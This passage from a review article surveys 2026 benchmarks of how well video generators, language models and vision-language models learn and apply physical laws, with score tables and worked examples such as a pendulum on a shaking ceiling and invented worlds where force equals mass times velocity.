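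The best of the five video generators, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1, and only 0.315 on generating the full motion. The next table gives each generator's average over the five tasks, by type of case:

| Generator | Several laws | Gravity | Momentum | Rest or steady motion | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.389 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.459 | 0.487 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.387 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.352 | 0.394 |
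| Veo 3.1 | 0.235 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.270 | 0.356 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.200 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.224 | 0.310 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.146 | 0.208 |

Cases with several laws are usually harder because the result of one stage becomes the starting point of the next. Suppose a block slides down a ramp, leaves the edge of a table at three metres per second and falls 0.8 metres, landing about 1.2 metres away. If a generator makes the block 20 per cent too slow on the ramp, it will land 20 per cent too close to the table even if the fall itself is perfect. Seedance 2.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.2 all did worse on these cases than on any single law. The other two generators did worse on gravity alone than on these cases.

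All five did worse on real footage than on simulations. The laws are the same in both, so the most likely reason is that objects are harder to recognise and follow in real scenes. The two sources also contain different mixes of experiments, which may also contribute to the gap.

These averages include skills that have little to do with physics. Wan 2.2 scored 0.009 on choosing a formula, probably because it could not write a legible answer inside a video. GPT Image 2, which combines image generation with language understanding, scored 0.824 on that task and 0.704 overall. Like the students who can recite a law but still misjudge a collision, it did much worse at producing the motion, scoring 0.406 even though it had to draw only a few still frames.

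### An object hanging from a shaken ceiling

These benchmarks give one score for a whole motion, so a generator could get most of the score by reproducing the largest and simplest part. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) divides a single motion into parts and tests each one. Its scene shows a lamp or another object hanging on a rigid rod from a ceiling that shakes from side to side, as in an earthquake.

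The researchers began with six pretrained video generators. None could produce a normal pendulum swing in any of 60 test cases, and most could not preserve the object's shape. The researchers then trained small add-on modules for each generator on 5,206 simulated videos based on the movements of 15 modelled buildings in 91 recorded earthquakes. They used the usual training objective of removing noise, with no term for physics. The generators received the first frame, the movement of the ceiling and two numbers for the pendulum's length.

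The correct motion obeys this equation:

θ̈ + 2ζω θ̇ + ω² sin θ = −(ü / L) cos θ, where ω² = g / L

Here θ is the rod's angle from the vertical, and θ̇ and θ̈ are its angular velocity and angular acceleration. The ζ term, with ζ = 0.005, is a slight damping that makes the swing die away. The sin θ term is gravity's pull back towards the lowest point. On the right, ü is the ceiling's acceleration, which pushes the object the opposite way relative to its support. L is the effective length, which depends on how the mass is distributed, and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

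The first test concerned resonance. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the pendulum has a fixed natural rhythm. A one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing there and back. If the ceiling moves much more slowly than that, the object follows it. Shaking the ceiling close to the natural rhythm builds up a large swing, while much faster shaking leaves the object almost still. All six generators reproduced this pattern, and their response at resonance was within 6 per cent of the correct value.

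For the second test, the researchers measured whether the object stayed on its arc. A rigid rod forces it to rise as it moves sideways. If D is its distance from the pivot and x its sideways displacement, the rise is

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x² / 2D

An object one metre below the pivot therefore rises two centimetres when it moves 20 centimetres sideways. The ceiling moves only horizontally, so its recorded movement does not directly specify this rise. Five generators kept the object close enough to the arc to pass. The sixth, SANA-Video 2.0, failed on swings between 10 and 30 degrees.

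### Why a wide swing takes longer

The third test was the hardest. At wide angles sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so gravity pulls the object back less strongly than a simple proportional rule would imply. At 60 degrees the pull is about 17 per cent weaker, and the swing takes longer. With the starting angle θ₀ in radians and Tₙ as the period of a very small swing, the period without damping is

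T = Tₙ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

At 10 degrees (0.1745 radians), T = 1.0019 Tₙ. At 60 degrees (1.0472 radians), the first correction is 0.0685, the second is 0.0043 and the rest add about 0.0003, so T = 1.0732 Tₙ. The wide swing therefore takes 7.1 per cent longer (1.0732 / 1.0019 = 1.071). For a one-metre pendulum, the period rises from 2.01 to 2.15 seconds, so the wide swing falls about 0.4 of a cycle behind over a 12-second video.

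The training videos contained very little evidence of this effect, which accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement. Most of that share came from the 1 per cent of two-second clips in which the object swung beyond 45 degrees.

To test for it, the researchers released the object from various angles with the ceiling still. In one version, the generators first received two seconds of correct motion ending in the release position, and in the other, only a single frame of that position.

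| Generator | Resonance | Arc | Longer period, two seconds of motion | Longer period, single frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass in three of four runs |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Helios | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Kandinsky World Model 1.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

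A generator passed if its typical result was closer to the correct lengthening than to no lengthening. This is a generous standard. After two seconds of motion, the five generators that passed produced between 60 and 132 per cent of the correct lengthening.

Li and colleagues tested whether the generators had copied the period from the two seconds of motion they were shown. The researchers replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but had the same period at every angle. Copying would have eliminated the lengthening of the period at larger angles. Instead, the lengthening shrank by at most a fifth of its correct size, and even that difference faded within six seconds.

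### Law, state and propagation

Predicting the swing from the equation also requires the object's angle and angular velocity at some moment. Two seconds of video show both, but a single frame shows only the angle, so the generator has to infer that the object is at rest. That is difficult at 60 degrees, because every training video began with the object at rest near its lowest point. Close to that position, at 10 and 20 degrees, all six generators made the object swing in at least 78 of 80 attempts.

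HunyuanVideo-1.5 is the clearest case. Given a single frame of the pendulum at 60 degrees, it left the object hanging motionless in mid-air in all 40 attempts. Given two seconds of motion that ended in the same position, it produced a swing with a suitably longer period. Its parameters were identical in both tests, so it froze the object because it lacked a usable state, not because it had failed to learn how a pendulum swings.

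A single wrong video is therefore weak evidence that a generator has not learned a law. A test for the law should supply the state as clearly as possible. Several frames show the state more clearly than one, which may also help explain why VideoPoet and Lumiere did better on Physics-IQ when given several. But people often start a generator from a single picture, and an ability that appears only after two seconds of correct motion is of limited use to them.

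A long video can go badly wrong even if the generator follows the law well within each piece of it, because propagation, or carrying the state forward, can fail separately. The generators in this experiment made a 12-second video in six pieces, starting each piece after the first from the last two seconds of the one before. Those frames were the only record of the object's position and velocity, so small errors accumulated from piece to piece. When the researchers supplied the correct previous frames instead, they removed 61 to 76 per cent of the horizontal error. When they froze those frames, so that the position was right but nothing moved, the errors became roughly ten times as large.

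### Copying, extrapolation and impacts

The experiment also provides evidence on whether video generators copy the nearest training case, as reported in 2024. The training pendulums had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. From each generated swing, they calculated the length that would produce it. A model that copied its nearest training case would have given results of about 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The lengths calculated for Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Helios instead fell outside the training range in the correct direction every time. Wan 2.2's typical error was at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training lengths differed from the test lengths by 14 to 17 per cent.

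Pretraining on large collections of video seems to help with unfamiliar cases. The researchers trained two smaller networks on the pendulum videos alone. On familiar kinds of cases, these networks had about half of Wan 2.2's error, and with two seconds of motion they reproduced the longer period. But they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, whereas Wan 2.2 did so in all 36. They also merged three hanging objects into one. As with the orbit networks, the model with the lowest prediction error did not extrapolate best.

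The generators took the pendulum's length from the picture and largely ignored the numbers in the prompt. Changing the numbers should have changed the natural period by 17 per cent, but the natural period implied by Wan 2.2's motion typically changed by only 0.3 per cent. Ignoring the numbers helped when they were wrong, but it also means that a user could not change the motion by typing in a different length.

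Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it in new cases, regardless of how the network produces that motion. By that definition, five video generators learned a good approximation of the pendulum's law. Most of the evidence comes from plain side views on a black background, after training on the same kind of scene, so it shows what the generators can learn from suitable videos, not how the released models behave without this training. Without further training, Wan 2.2 also animated a photograph of a real lamp so that it swung with the right timing.

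Brief events such as collisions were harder to learn. The researchers trained Wan 2.2 on two further systems, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on the floor during an earthquake. The block should lose speed each time it hits the floor, but in the generated videos it lost at most 31 per cent of the correct amount. V-JEPA and the generator trained on infant-style animations were also weak on collisions. Li and colleagues suggest that collisions are harder to learn because they last only a moment, whereas gravity acts throughout every swing.

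### Do the videos change when gravity does?

A generator that shows a can falling plausibly on Earth might show it falling just as fast on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, tested ten generators without training them for the task. The prompts specified gravity, friction or starting speed for everyday scenes, such as a book sliding into a can. The full test used 100 cases, each with four styles of prompt, which gave 4,000 videos across the ten generators.

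To find out what gravity a video actually showed, the researchers simulated the same scene many times with different values and chose the one whose motion fitted best. They had to keep everything else fixed, because different causes can produce the same motion. An object sliding on a level surface slows down at a rate of

a = μg

where μ is the coefficient of friction. A box that slows by 2.9 metres per second every second could be on Earth with a coefficient of 0.3 or on the Moon with one of 1.8. Only someone who already knows the friction can work out the gravity.

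For correct simulated videos, this method estimated gravity with an error of 3.6 per cent, friction with 1.4 per cent and speed with 1.1 per cent. The lowest errors for any generator were 73.5, 68.7 and 53.5 per cent respectively. These figures are only a rough guide to how wrong a typical video is, because they come from the tenth of the results in each scene that determined the value most precisely, and any that remained unmeasurable counted as 100 per cent errors.

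Comparing the gravity requested in the prompt with the gravity estimated from the video's motion shows the failure to respond more clearly. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.13 and +0.16 for the ten generators, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. In one case, the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, but the motion in MiniMax-H3's video matched 11.8, which is more than Earth's 9.8. The first frame can't show the strength of gravity, so if these generators rely mainly on that frame, as those in the pendulum experiment did, they would tend to ignore a value given only in the text.

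Li, Zhang and colleagues also created pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, while a slower one leaves it on the table. MiniMax-H3 got about 67 to 70 per cent of single scenes near such a turning point right, but it got both scenes right in only 19 to 23 per cent of pairs. A version of Wan 2.2 had the best result for pairs, 42 per cent, with prompts that described the expected outcome. Without such descriptions, no generator got more than 12 per cent of pairs right.

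A generator that always shows the same outcome gets one scene in every pair right, so it scores 50 per cent on single scenes and zero on pairs. PhysRVG had almost exactly these scores, and objects barely moved in its videos. It also had the best result of the ten generators on one common measure of visual similarity. A still copy of the first frame would have scored better than all ten on that measure, because most of the picture in these scenes never changes.

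Further training helped, though unevenly. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller version of Wan 2.2 on simulated videos of 16 kinds of interaction and added a module that reads the numbers in the prompt. On four kinds of interaction left out of training, the error in speed fell from 93 per cent to between 13 and 16 per cent, and the error in gravity from 140 per cent to between 40 and 69 per cent, but these interactions involved no new objects or ranges of values. Success on pairs stayed at 15 per cent or below, so a closer match to the requested numbers did not reliably produce the right events.

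### Information that a generator may not use

A generator that produces wrong motion may still contain information that could have prevented the error. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* probes three generators on IntPhys and InfLevel, the older tests of possible and impossible events. The researchers ran each generator's noise-removal steps backwards, from an existing video to noise, and recorded the network's activations along the way.

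Probes trained on the activations of a small version of Wan classified 81 per cent of individual videos correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. Both figures are averages over all layers, so they don't compare each model's best layer. They also aren't comparable with V-JEPA's surprise scores. The information the probes use seems to arise inside the generator, because probes trained on the compressed video it receives as input were 50 per cent accurate, the same as guessing.

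The researchers also used simulated videos of thrown balls from Kang and colleagues' 2024 study. Probes recovered each ball's starting position almost perfectly from the generators' activations, and its starting velocity nearly as well. Position and velocity are part of the ball's state, and a network can record them from a video it is given without having any rule for how the ball will move next.

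A generator might not use what a probe can read, for at least two reasons. First, its output may depend on other activations. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and calculates the brightness of a pixel as 2a. If b is high whenever a video shows something impossible, a probe can read b with perfect accuracy, but changing b will not change the picture.

The other reason is that recognising an event is a different task from producing one. The probed activations came from finished videos, with varying amounts of noise, in which the impossible event had already happened. When a generator makes a new video from pure noise, there is no finished event to recognise. It has to determine the ball's path while the picture is still forming, so a signal that becomes clear only once the ball has passed through the wall may come too late to prevent this.

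To find which layers influence the output, the researchers added noise to one layer at a time while the small Wan model generated videos, then used the probes to judge how plausible the results were. Noise reduced plausibility most in the early layers, especially around the third to fifth, although the probes detected plausibility best at about layer 22 of 30. But random noise disrupts everything a layer carries, including shapes and textures, so the experiment can't show whether the generator was using information about physical plausibility in particular.

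## Can language models apply the physical rules they can state?

By late 2026, the best language models could apply known physical laws to new, research-level problems with very few mistakes. They were much less reliable when they had to work out an unfamiliar law from observations and then use it. Most of the evidence for that weakness comes from invented worlds, and some of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

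### Fifty unpublished problems

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models failed to solve most research-level problems in theoretical physics. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, which are language models with tools for searching the web and running programs, on 50 unpublished problems. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 at an average cost of under three dollars per problem.

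Specialists contributed the problems, which range from fluid flow to quantum field theory. Many took a calculation they had recently published and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In one problem, the agents had to redo a published five-dimensional black hole calculation in four dimensions. Two weaker agents, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

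| Agent's model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so a gap of a few problems may be chance. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions. Faulty marking may be common in this field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded answers, they found broken evaluations and saw that leading benchmarks were nearly solved.

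The marking covered only final answers. The one problem that no agent solved showed a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Its wording was somewhat loose, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it was also unusual in asking for the law behind the data. Chandra and colleagues add that before such problems can exist, physicists must construct a theory, choose a good question and turn it into a calculation, and that agents still need human experts for this. *PHYRD* (2026) tests something a little closer to that work, using 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions of a published result. The remaining failures on those problems involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

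### Recall, reasoning and altered laws

A model can reach a right answer by remembering the solution, by adapting a method it remembers, or by deriving the result from the law. Using unpublished problems makes it unlikely that the model remembered the solution, but does not show whether it adapted a method or derived the result. The agents did almost as well without web search, even on problems that depend on formulas from specialist papers, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that the models had memorised large parts of the literature. Physicists also rely on remembered methods, but the ability to derive a result matters when a remembered method no longer applies.

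Altered-law tests describe an imagined world with different physical laws, where the textbook formula gives the wrong number. A researcher can state the new law and ask what follows from it, which tests whether the model can apply a rule. The researcher can instead supply only observations, but then the model must discover the rule before applying it, so failing this harder task does not show that the model cannot apply a rule it has been told.

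*TheoPhysEval* happens to include two problems that state an altered law. In ordinary electrodynamics, the influence of a moving charge spreads at the speed of light. In these problems it arrives slightly later, so a charge's own past motion also exerts a force on it. One problem asks where two charges will be after the time ten ordinary orbits would take. With web search, Astra solved both problems, which is good evidence that a current model can apply an unfamiliar law once someone has written it down. However, Astra could also run programs, and a program that solves the stated equations would not substitute a textbook formula for them.

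### Three worlds with other laws

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) reports a much more detailed test of discovery. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds, five times each.

In the first world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Suppose someone pushes a 2-kilogram block with a steady force of 10 newtons, and take the constant that reconciles the units as 1. Then

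v = F / m = 10 / 2 = 5 metres per second

The block moves at 5 metres per second from the first instant, covers 20 metres in four seconds, and stops as soon as the push ends. Under ordinary physics without friction, the same push would make the block gain 5 metres per second every second. After four seconds it would have covered 40 metres and be moving at 20 metres per second, and it would keep moving after the push ended.

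The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics. Heavier things fall faster, smoke rises because its natural place is above, and a cart stops soon after people stop pushing it. Textbooks usually present this theory as a mistake, so a model has to ignore their corrections.

Zhang calls the third Decay World. In it, every directly measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent per second, without friction or any other cause. These quantities include the swing of a weight on a spring, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin rate of a top and the radius of an orbit. A swing of 10 centimetres shrinks to 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

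The models never saw these laws. They received ten or 12 observations in everyday language and worked through four stages:

1. find a small set of rules that explains the observations;
2. restate the rules precisely, including where they apply;
3. predict what happens in new situations;
4. review the earlier work for errors.

Each stage ran in a new session where the model saw only the text it had written earlier. In the first stage, Zhang also banned many terms from modern physics, such as "acceleration" and "energy", and counted any use of a banned word as a failure, even if the model used it only to reject the idea.

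Zhang fixed the marking criteria before running the tests. Two language models, a Claude and a GPT, then each marked every answer separately. A person settled the disputed cases in any world where the models disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers, which happened in all three worlds. To pass, a run needed correct rules, a correct restatement and correct predictions in every scenario. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be concise and well organised. The self-review did not affect the result.

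| | F = mv | Aristotle | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, runs passed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5, runs passed | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, runs passed | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All runs passed | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Faulty runs in which self-review reported no error | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 | 10 of 15 |

### Where the runs went wrong

In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time and failed three runs only because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to the ordinary law of motion in four of its five runs. Nine of the 15 runs would have passed on physics alone. Among 45 numerical predictions, Zhang found none in which a model got the direction of a change right but used the ordinary formula for the amount. Under the ordinary formula, for example, pushing the block for twice as long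 takes it four times as far, whereas in this world it should go only twice as far.

The Aristotelian answers often included modern ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 described some bodies as "denser", which uses the banned concept of density. In another run it predicted how a feather would fall in an airless chamber, although a vacuum is impossible in Aristotle's physics.

Zhang had been looking for cases where a model gets the direction of a change right but the amount wrong, and found them in Decay World. None of the 60 numerical predictions had a quantity changing in the wrong direction, but 23 gave the wrong amount. In the most common error, the model assumed that the energy decayed and calculated everything else from it. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1 per cent per second, a 10-centimetre swing would still be about 6 centimetres after 100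 seconds. If the swing itself shrank at that rate, it would be 3.7 centimetres, which is the correct answer.

Zhang concludes that the models' calculations did not match their qualitative intuition. That reading is plausible, but the models' perfect record at predicting the direction of change is unimpressive, because everything in the observations shrinks. Eight of the 15 runs had also failed at the first stage, most often because the model missed that a single rate applies to all four kinds of system. Since each model made its predictions from its own written rules, some of the wrong amounts may come from an incomplete rule rather than from misapplying a correct one.

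The model usually missed these mistakes when it reviewed its own work. Across the three worlds, 30 runs had a physics error, and the model's review reported no errors in 22 of them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a related weakness, which is that agents did not consistently choose the best law from the candidates they had produced.

### How far the results can be trusted

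Zhang acknowledges that five runs per model in each world are too few to rank the models. One author designed the worlds and the pass criteria, and another author might have set the criteria differently. The banned words are also a problem because avoiding a word is a different skill from reasoning without the concept.

The two marking models were also unreliable. In each world's first human-checked round, the Claude judge agreed with the person on three of 17 disputed cases about Aristotle's world but on ten of 12 about the F = mv world. In Decay World, the GPT judge often reported banned words that were not in the answer or not on the list. A person caught such errors only where the judges disagreed, so errors that both judges made could have gone uncorrected.

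Zhang did not test people on the tasks, so it is hard to judge how bad six passes out of 15 is. Many university students misjudge the path of a ball leaving a curved tube in the real world, so few would probably pass every stage in an invented world. Other studies have compared models with experts on ordinary physics, but their results quickly go out of date. Zhang cites a 2025 set of 500 original problems on which human experts scored 61.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9 per cent.

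The three models are also no longer the newest. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October, including GPT-6 Astra, on real scientific laws and altered versions of them. For 20 classic laws, the models saw a fixed set of four observations and had to find the exact formula. They succeeded in 58.6 per cent of runs with the real laws and in none with the altered ones.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. Part of the gap probably has simpler causes. A model that already knows the real law can fill in what only four observations leave out, and the alterations add terms and interactions that can make a law harder for anyone to find. Consistent with this, success also fell, from 21.3 to 8.9 per cent, for relationships from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models are unlikely to have memorised.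 When models could choose their own experiments, Astra's success on altered versions of these recent relationships rose from 9.7 to 16.7 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3 to 1.4 per cent.

### Finding laws by experiment

Several other tests let models experiment in a simulator. One of them, NewtonBench, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026). Some tasks alter the law of gravity so that the force weakens with r^1.5 instead of r², which makes it an eighth as strong at four times the distance instead of a sixteenth. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved roughly 30 per cent of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that even slight noise in the measurements halved that share.

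Wiemann and colleagues built 22 stranger worlds, some with invisible particles or forces that vary over time. A model places test particles, observes how they move and revises its hypotheses over several rounds. It passes only if its final law predicts new motion accurately and its written explanation identifies the important features. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt, and in half of them at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 22 per cent and 36 per cent. GPT-5.5's laws predicted motion more accurately, but Claude's explanations scored slightly higher on average. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. The orbit networks had shown a similar gap between predicting motion and finding the law.

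These tests hint to the models that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint. It placed 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asked them only to explore and report what they learned. In 14 scenes, one law differed from ordinary physics, so that heavier objects might fall more slowly, for instance. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of runs, and the other 11 models never did.

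In one scene, a force drove a red ball north but paused for a while after any push. When the ball started moving by itself, Astra dropped its planned experiment, investigated the movement and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan. Such lapses may be common. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the recorded investigations.

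Astra's evidence supported its claims in 97.6 per cent of runs, but its score was low because the claims usually left out part of the law, such as how an attraction between red balls depended on distance. A hint about the law and an explicit request to look for one raised its success rate to 28.6 per cent. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns made no difference, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. Another language model marked the reports. No people tried the task, so the human level is unknown here too.

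*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary physical laws, so it can show whether models have trouble with experiments themselves. Seven models answered questions about 105 mechanical scenes by applying forces, moving objects and taking measurements. They answered between 25 and 67 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the number of rounds allowed.

In one of the failures, a model knew the formula for the coefficient of friction but used the wrong angle. The coefficient between a block and a ramp is μ = tan θ, where θ is the angle at which the block just begins to slide, so an experimenter has to tilt the ramp until the block moves. The model instead used the angle at which the ramp already stood in the scene. If the ramp is at 20 degrees and the block would first slip at 30, that mistake gives a coefficient of 0.36 instead of 0.58.

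Chan and colleagues attribute most failures to this sort of poor procedure, including stopping too early, rather than to gaps in the models' concepts. Some models did much better with more rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.5 per cent with five rounds to 66.7 per cent with 20, but GPT-5.5 stayed near 50 per cent throughout. The automatic marking was strict, and the researchers identified 150 rejected answers that were acceptable apart from their form or rounding. These made up only about 5 per cent of all answers, so strict marking does not explain the low scores.

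### Does rewording a problem change the answer?

A model that works from the physics of a problem should give the same answer when only the wording changes. The best-known evidence that rewording sometimes changes a model's answer comes from mathematics. Zhang recounts a 2024 study in which irrelevant additions to school arithmetic problems lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points in some cases. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked small models to alter a mathematics or programming question and then change it back. More accurate models did not always return to their original answer more often than less accurate ones.

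Evidence from physics is less direct. In one *TheoPhysEval* problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting conditions from a related paper, although the question specified different ones. It made this mistake only when it could search the web, so the error probably came from the paper it had just found rather than from memory. A model could make the same mistake if an engineer gave it the manual for a similar machine.

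Instructions can also change the result, because the models could organise their rules but often did so only when asked. When Zhang added a paragraph asking for the smallest possible set of rules, with links between them, the share of well-organised rule sets in the F = mv world doubled.

A model can answer two versions of a question differently even when its reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their final runs that two of their 50 questions did not specify a convention, so more than one number was acceptable. A fair test of the effect of wording would change only the phrasing, not the law, quantities or conventions, and would ask each version several times, because a model can also give different answers to the same question.

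## Can models apply physical rules to what they see?

The best language models make few mistakes with known physical laws when a problem gives every mass, speed and angle in words. When the problem is shown in a picture, a vision-language model has to get those values from the image first. In tests up to November 2026, even the newest models often failed at picture problems, and not always for the same reason.

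Suppose a model has to estimate a ball's speed from a video of a pool table. It must find the ball in each frame, measure its width and movement in pixels, and convert pixels into metres. If the ball is 57 millimetres wide and spans 20 pixels, each pixel covers 2.85 millimetres, so a ball moving 400 pixels per second travels at 1.14 metres per second. A model that uses the correct method but mismeasures the width as 25 pixels gets 0.91 metres per second.

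To predict whether a moving ball will hit another, a model must judge the ball's direction accurately. An error of one degree puts the predicted path about five centimetres off after three metres, which is enough to turn a hit into a miss. The wrong prediction then looks like ignorance of physics. A failure could therefore mean that the model misread the scene, lacks the physical rule, or cannot work out what follows from it.

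### Is the amount still the same?

Piaget tested whether children understand conservation, the principle that an amount can stay the same when its appearance changes. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 192 videos modelled on Piaget's tasks, in which someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours liquid into a glass of a different shape or remoulds a lump of playdough. The model receives several frames from a video and chooses one of three answers, such as "the same", "more in the upper row" and "more in the lower row".

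The correct answer is always "the same", so a model could score 100 per cent without looking at the frames. The researchers therefore filmed 192 matching control videos in which the amount does change. The person adds a coin, lengthens an extendable straw, leaves some liquid in the first glass or keeps back some of the playdough. A model that always answers "the same" gets all of these wrong. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

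| System | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both videos in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| People | 98.6 | 98.2 | 96.7 |

Without the controls, the small InternVL model would have appeared to understand conservation better than Gemini. Across all 112 models, those that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed.

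To find the source of this tendency, Luo and colleagues gave 62 of the models blank white images instead of the frames. The models answered "the same" in 71 to 86 per cent of cases. That answer is reasonable for two blank images, but the models also gave it in 68 to 74 per cent of cases when they received only the question. With real videos of unchanged amounts, models correctly answered "the same" only about 60 per cent of the time. The wording of the question seems to favour "the same", and the real frames made models less likely to give that answer even when it was correct.

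Giving the models more frames did not reliably help. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not show how well systems from late 2026 would do.

### Does a larger model do better?

In the conservation study, model size explained only 2 per cent of the variation in scores when the amount stayed the same and 24 per cent when it changed. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already made a broader claim about scale in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, which tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, ranging from object permanence to tool use. GPT-4o scored 97 per cent on tool use, where people scored 92, but only 53 per cent on object permanence, where people scored 88.

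Li, Gao and colleagues found that seven of the nine abilities children develop earlier improved significantly less with model size than the later ones did. Perspective-taking, or judging what someone else can see, got worse as models grew. The researchers also paired 45 questions with altered images that reversed the correct answer. Some of the largest models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. The researchers conclude that scaling up models does not by itself give them the core knowledge that children develop early.

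The comparison is weaker than one might expect from the number of models, because models from different developers differ in training as well as size. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better on ten of the 12 abilities, but later results have superseded that finding. In 2026, extra reasoning made a very large difference on billiard scenes.

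### Measuring the video or guessing?

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) asks models for numerical answers to more than 3,300 questions about 569 short videos. Each prompt gives one real measurement, such as the diameter of a ball, and asks for another, which may be a size, speed or acceleration. If objects also move towards or away from the camera, the prompt includes their distance from it.

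Each answer's score is the percentage of ten tolerances, ranging from 90 per cent down to 5 per cent, that exceed its error. An answer that is 25 per cent too high falls within seven of them and scores 70. GPT-5.1 had the highest average of the models, 53.1, and people averaged 55.6. The human average is a modest standard because people judged the videos by eye. A program that measured the pixels exactly could get almost every answer right.

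To test whether models were measuring at all, the researchers removed the video from 161 questions. They then restored the video and multiplied the measurement in the prompt by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which should change the answer by the same factor.

| Model | Video, true measurement | No video | Video, altered measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
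| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

When the video was removed, models could only guess from typical sizes and speeds, yet most of these scores fell by less than a third, and GPT-5's rose. Puyin Li, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Can’t Do Physics Well* (2026) that "VLMs are very successful guessers." But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each lost about 15 points or more without the video, so the paper's conclusion that models hardly use it is too strong.

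The results with altered measurements are harder to interpret. One prompt gave a car's length as 6,000 metres and asked for its width. If the car looks two and a half times as long as it is wide, the answer is 2,400 metres. Models tended to give answers closer to ordinary sizes, which may mean they ignored the number or treated it as a mistake.

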